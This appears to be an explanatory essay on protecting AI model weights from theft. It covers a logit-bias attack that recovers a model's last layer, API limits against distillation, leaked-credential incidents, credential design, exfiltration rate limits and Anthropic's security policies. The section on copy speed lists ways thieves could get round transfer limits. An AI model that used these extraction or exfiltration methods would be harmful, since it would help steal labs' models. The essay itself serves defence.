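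OpenAI's API didn't return all the scores. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let users add a number of their choice to any token's score, for example to make the model favour a word. By adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i, the researchers could push it into the top five and compare it with the token R that was normally likeliest:

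z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The z's are the original scores and the y's are the log-probabilities the API returned. If B is 20, y_R is −13 and y_i is about 0, then R's original score was 7 higher than i's. Each query revealed the scores of four tokens relative to R's, so the researchers could cover the whole vocabulary by repeating the query with different tokens.

Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension, h, of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for about $1 and of babbage (2,048) for about $2. Recovering the two models' last layers cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding h cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layers of these models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that all the hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

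OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested is to refuse any request that both uses logit bias and asks for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can keep adjusting the bias until a token becomes the model's first choice, then infer the token's score from the bias needed.

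Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. There doesn't seem to be a published attack that recovers a whole production model this way. A thief with a limited number of queries would gain much more by using them for distillation.

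### Which limits matter most before release?

| What the thief wants | Requests needed | Limit that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | A few | None of these |
| A measure of what the model can do | Tens to hundreds | None of these |
| A small training set | Thousands | Hiding the reasoning |
| A large training set | Millions | A volume cap |
| The last layer's weights | Millions of very short ones | Restricting logit bias and probabilities |

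For a pre-release endpoint, a volume cap is probably the most valuable of these limits, because it works against large-scale distillation even if nobody notices the theft. It should count requests as well as dollars. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million queries to find ada's hidden dimension, but paid only about $1 for them, so a spending cap would not have stopped them. With a limit of 10,000 requests a day, the same work would have taken as much as 200 days.

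Hiding the model's reasoning comes next, since it makes each stolen answer less useful and is the only one of these limits that does much against a small, careful distiller. It also hinders evaluators the most, because some of them can't do their work without seeing the reasoning. Restricting probabilities and logit bias protects less, but does little harm when evaluators don't need them. Some evaluators do need them, for instance to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to show up in a few hundred samples.

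A lab can decide whether to expose a model's raw reasoning separately for each part of an evaluation. It could issue one key that returns only answers, for agents that run overnight on rented machines, and a second key with a low request limit that returns the raw reasoning. The evaluator could use the second key only for the tests that need it, from one well-guarded computer.

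## What do these lessons imply for protecting the model weights?

If a thief uses a model through the lab's endpoint, every request goes through the lab's servers, so the lab can log the requests and revoke the key. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model on suitable rented chips without a key, and the lab can't see what they do with the copy or recall it. The lab's classifiers don't come with the weights, and the thief can train away the refusals built into the model itself.

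The Mythos Preview case gives an idea of how quickly a lab can end stolen access through an endpoint. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) eventually gave a short account of what is almost certainly the same incident. According to a commentary on the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. The press had described a lucky guess at the model's address, though the group may have needed both the key and the address. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, and that Mythos Preview was running without its biological filters.

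The contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had been copying weights, they could have finished before Anthropic responded.

In the rough formula for a lost key, the damage stops growing when the key stops working. The damage from stolen weights has no such end point, and rate limits and spending caps don't apply to a model running on someone else's machines. A lab therefore has to prevent the theft or slow the copying enough for someone to interrupt it.

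Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to misuse a model through its endpoint, so they may make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Anthropic itself argues this, according to ai.rud.is.

### Which credentials lead to the weights?

An API key for an endpoint normally lets its holder send requests to the model and nothing more. Several other credentials at a lab or its partners could lead to the weights:

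| Credential | How it could lead to the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage key | It reads the files directly |
| Build system token | It puts new code on machines that can read the weights |
| Cloud administrator's login | It can grant access to storage or copy whole disks |
| Staff account | It opens whatever the employee can open |
| Hosting partner's login | It may open the copy in the partner's data centre |

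Storage keys give an attacker the most direct route to the weights, because weights are ordinary files until a server loads them. A less obvious route is through the lab's release system, which puts new code on the machines that run the model. An attacker who controls that system could add a few lines that copy the weights. The attacker in the LiteLLM case took over a release system, but was after credentials.

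Securing staff accounts matters more when employees keep their own copies of the weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still stored weights on laptops and other work machines, but expected labs to move them into data centres.

Hosting partners add storage systems and administrators. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. It also had a version of them for US national security work on Amazon's secret and top-secret networks. The machines that run a model must have its weights in some form, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published which of its partners' staff, if any, could read them.

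### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a link on GitHub for downloading their open-source image recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, as Wiz, the security company that found the mistake, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

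The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a bearer credential in the form of a signed web address for files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Whoever creates one chooses what it opens, what its holder may do and when it expires. The researchers got all three wrong:

- The token covered the whole storage account, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, although they could have limited it to particular files.
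- It let its holder change files as well as read them, TechTarget reported. A stranger could have put malicious code into the AI models that other people were downloading, a risk noted in OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023).
- It was valid until 2051, according to The Record.

Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 and told Microsoft, which revoked the token two days later, according to TechPlugged's *Massive Microsoft Azure Database Containing Sensitive Data Discovered and Locked Down*. By then, the link had been public for almost three years. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

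The token probably lasted so long partly because it wasn't on anyone's list of tokens. Wiz warned that these tokens were very hard to track because Azure's portal had no central way to manage them, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023).

Microsoft wanted people to download these models, so this wasn't a theft of secret weights. But the same mistake in a storage account of unreleased models would have exposed all of them. At one byte per parameter, 38 terabytes could hold 38 models with a trillion parameters each.

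Of the three mistakes, the overly broad scope did the most harm. A short expiry works for a link sent to one colleague, but a public download link has to keep working. If the team had kept the public files in a separate storage account, even a permanent link would have exposed nothing private. Read-only permission would have prevented tampering.

Companies still make storage mistakes like this. In March 2026, researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Fortune apparently learned of Mythos through this lapse. The files came from a web content management system, where there is no reason to store weights.

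### What should the serving system be able to read?

The programs that answer customers' requests accept input from strangers, so they are a likely place for an outsider to find a flaw. They should hold no credential that can read stored weights in bulk. Capital One's firewall had bulk read access to the bank's files.

The weights do have to get from storage to the machines that run the model. A safer way to move them would be:

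1. A separate loading program, which accepts nothing from customers, asks to read one model.
2. It gets a credential that covers only that model and expires within minutes.
3. It copies the weights into the memory of the machines that will run the model.
4. The credential expires before those machines start taking requests.
5. The program that receives customers' requests passes text to the model and gets text back, with no access to storage.

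An intruder who takes over the request program can get answers from the model, much as a customer can. One who takes full control of the machines running the model might still read weights from memory, but only those of models loaded there. Since labs split large models across many chips, one machine may hold only part of a model. If the intruder also obtained a broad storage credential, they could take every model the lab has stored, including unreleased ones.

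A lab could test this by giving a security tester control of a serving machine and asking them to download a model that machine isn't running.

### Making the weights harder to copy

At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. This stops an employee acting alone or a thief with one stolen login, but not a thief who has two logins or can switch off the rule. LiteLLM's attacker managed both. Approvers should therefore use physical security keys, and changing the rule should also require two people.

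Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer places to guard. If each place that holds a copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 3 per cent with 3 such places and about 26 per cent with 30. Backups and partly trained versions also count as copies and are easy to forget.

Encryption helps when the decryption key is harder to steal than the files. A lab can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. Someone with stolen storage credentials then gets only unreadable files. But in the cloud breaches, thieves bypassed encryption by taking over something that had permission to decrypt. The device should therefore check which program is requesting decryption as well as whether its login is valid.

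Confidential computing makes that check possible. A chip keeps a program's memory encrypted so that the machine's operator can't read it, and it can also prove what software it is running. A lab could use this when a partner hosts its model:

1. The lab sends the partner encrypted weights.
2. The partner's machine starts software that the lab has approved.
3. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of that software.
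4. The lab checks the signature and the fingerprint, then releases the decryption key into the protected memory.

The partner could then run the model without being able to copy it, if the chip resists attack and the approved software doesn't leak the weights. It is less clear how well this works for large models. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout its model development, but chose two other security projects in April.

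Anthropic has several controls aimed at stolen staff credentials. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour. Its systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks. The same kind of control kept the Drift thief out of Okta's account.

In 2024, Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as traps. Like honeytokens, these should cause few false alarms.

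### How long does it take to copy a model?

Weights are much larger than most stolen data, and a lab can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. The time needed to copy a model is:

t = 8Pb ÷ r

Here P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, and r is the connection's speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

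| Outgoing speed | One trillion-parameter model | 38 terabytes, as in Microsoft's case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 352 days |

The limit on transfer speed helps only if somebody notices the copying before it finishes. METR took about three weeks to notice its thief, and a lab would need a limit of about 4.4 megabits per second to make the copying last that long. Microsoft's link was public long enough for someone to copy everything behind it even at 10 megabits per second.

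Logins that expire after an hour are much more useful when transfer speed is also limited. In that hour, a thief could copy 450 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second, almost half the model. At 10 megabits per second, they could copy only 4.5 gigabytes, less than 0.5 per cent of it.

A low limit is practical for systems that serve answers because text is small. At roughly five bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second, ignoring the formatting sent with them. A very busy service might need 10 million tokens a second in total, or 400 megabits per second. A thief could copy the model in 5.6 hours at that speed, so the lab should limit each group of machines separately. It could also compare the data leaving each group with the answers in its logs, and investigate any large difference.

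Thieves have ways round these limits:

- Someone who controls ten groups of machines, each limited to 10 megabits per second, could copy the model in about 22 hours.
- Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the time, at some cost in quality.
- A copy from one cloud storage account to another might never cross the limited connection.
- Someone inside a data centre could carry a terabyte out in a pocket.

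Anthropic addresses the third by blocking anyone from writing weights to storage outside its own security perimeter. For the fourth, it added the physical security of data centres to its goals in October 2026, as it was building more of its own.

### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss weight security often refer to five levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably withstand.

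| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the target is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

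RAND judged that strong protection against state attackers was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies, according to Learn Anthropic, which summarises an Anthropic announcement that relied on this point. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top security level into requirements for AI data centres, but its publication doesn't mean that any lab meets them.

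### What Anthropic promises, and what it leaves out

Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it says are meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies.

ASL-3 doesn't cover state attackers with advanced methods, such as chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, lists well-resourced states among the threats to model weights.

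It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That presumably includes many of the engineers who run its models. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. A criminal with an engineer's stolen login is still an outsider, so ASL-3 should stop them. Anthropic now also counts AI agents with internal access as a source of insider risk.

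In August 2026, Anthropic still excluded the same attackers and said that no leading AI developer could withstand them, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic listed ten security controls but redacted its caveats on six without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete any one of the ten is.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version still current in December, separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry:

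| What the model can do | Anthropic's security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Probably about SL4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research into extreme security, and central logs of AI development | Probably about SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

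Anthropic says it can't commit to the last column alone. It thinks its models could plausibly reach the last row as soon as early 2027, but its broadest security goal, completing a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, has a target date of July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time a model can automate AI research, but given these dates, such a model could arrive first.

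### Is strict weight security worth the cost?

One objection is that security measures such as approvals and isolated networks slow research, because researchers constantly load, alter and inspect weights. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the lost productivity, but they lacked the physical security that a real version would need, and Anthropic has not published a figure for the loss. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's related worry that a careful lab which slows down will fall behind less careful ones.

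This is a good argument against a lab isolating everything on its own, but a weak one against the basic controls. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers gets 40 requests for direct access to weights each day, and each takes 15 minutes to approve. The researchers would wait a total of 10 hours a day, out of about 8,000 hours of work. Most of them don't need the files, because they can use tools that run or train a model without giving them access to the weights. Anthropic planned tools like this in 2024. It now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments, so its doubts about isolation don't seem to extend to every system.

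Another objection is that free models make weights less worth stealing. Researchers say that China's open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. ai.rud.is considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5, but gives no test results. If that is right, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

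A narrower gap between a lab's models and open-weight models reduces what a thief gains, but mostly for older models. If open-weight models are six months behind, stealing the weights on the day the lab finishes training gives the thief a six-month lead, while stealing them five months later gives a one-month lead. The lab should therefore protect a model most strictly before its release, which is also when the fewest machines need a copy.

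Free alternatives also don't protect against tampering. An attacker who can alter a lab's weights could change how the model behaves for every customer. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signing has revealed one rare, harmless fault.

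A more serious limit on weight security is that a competitor may be able to build a similar model without stealing one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent such leaks. But the competitor would still need time and computing power to train a model, whereas stolen weights could be running within hours.
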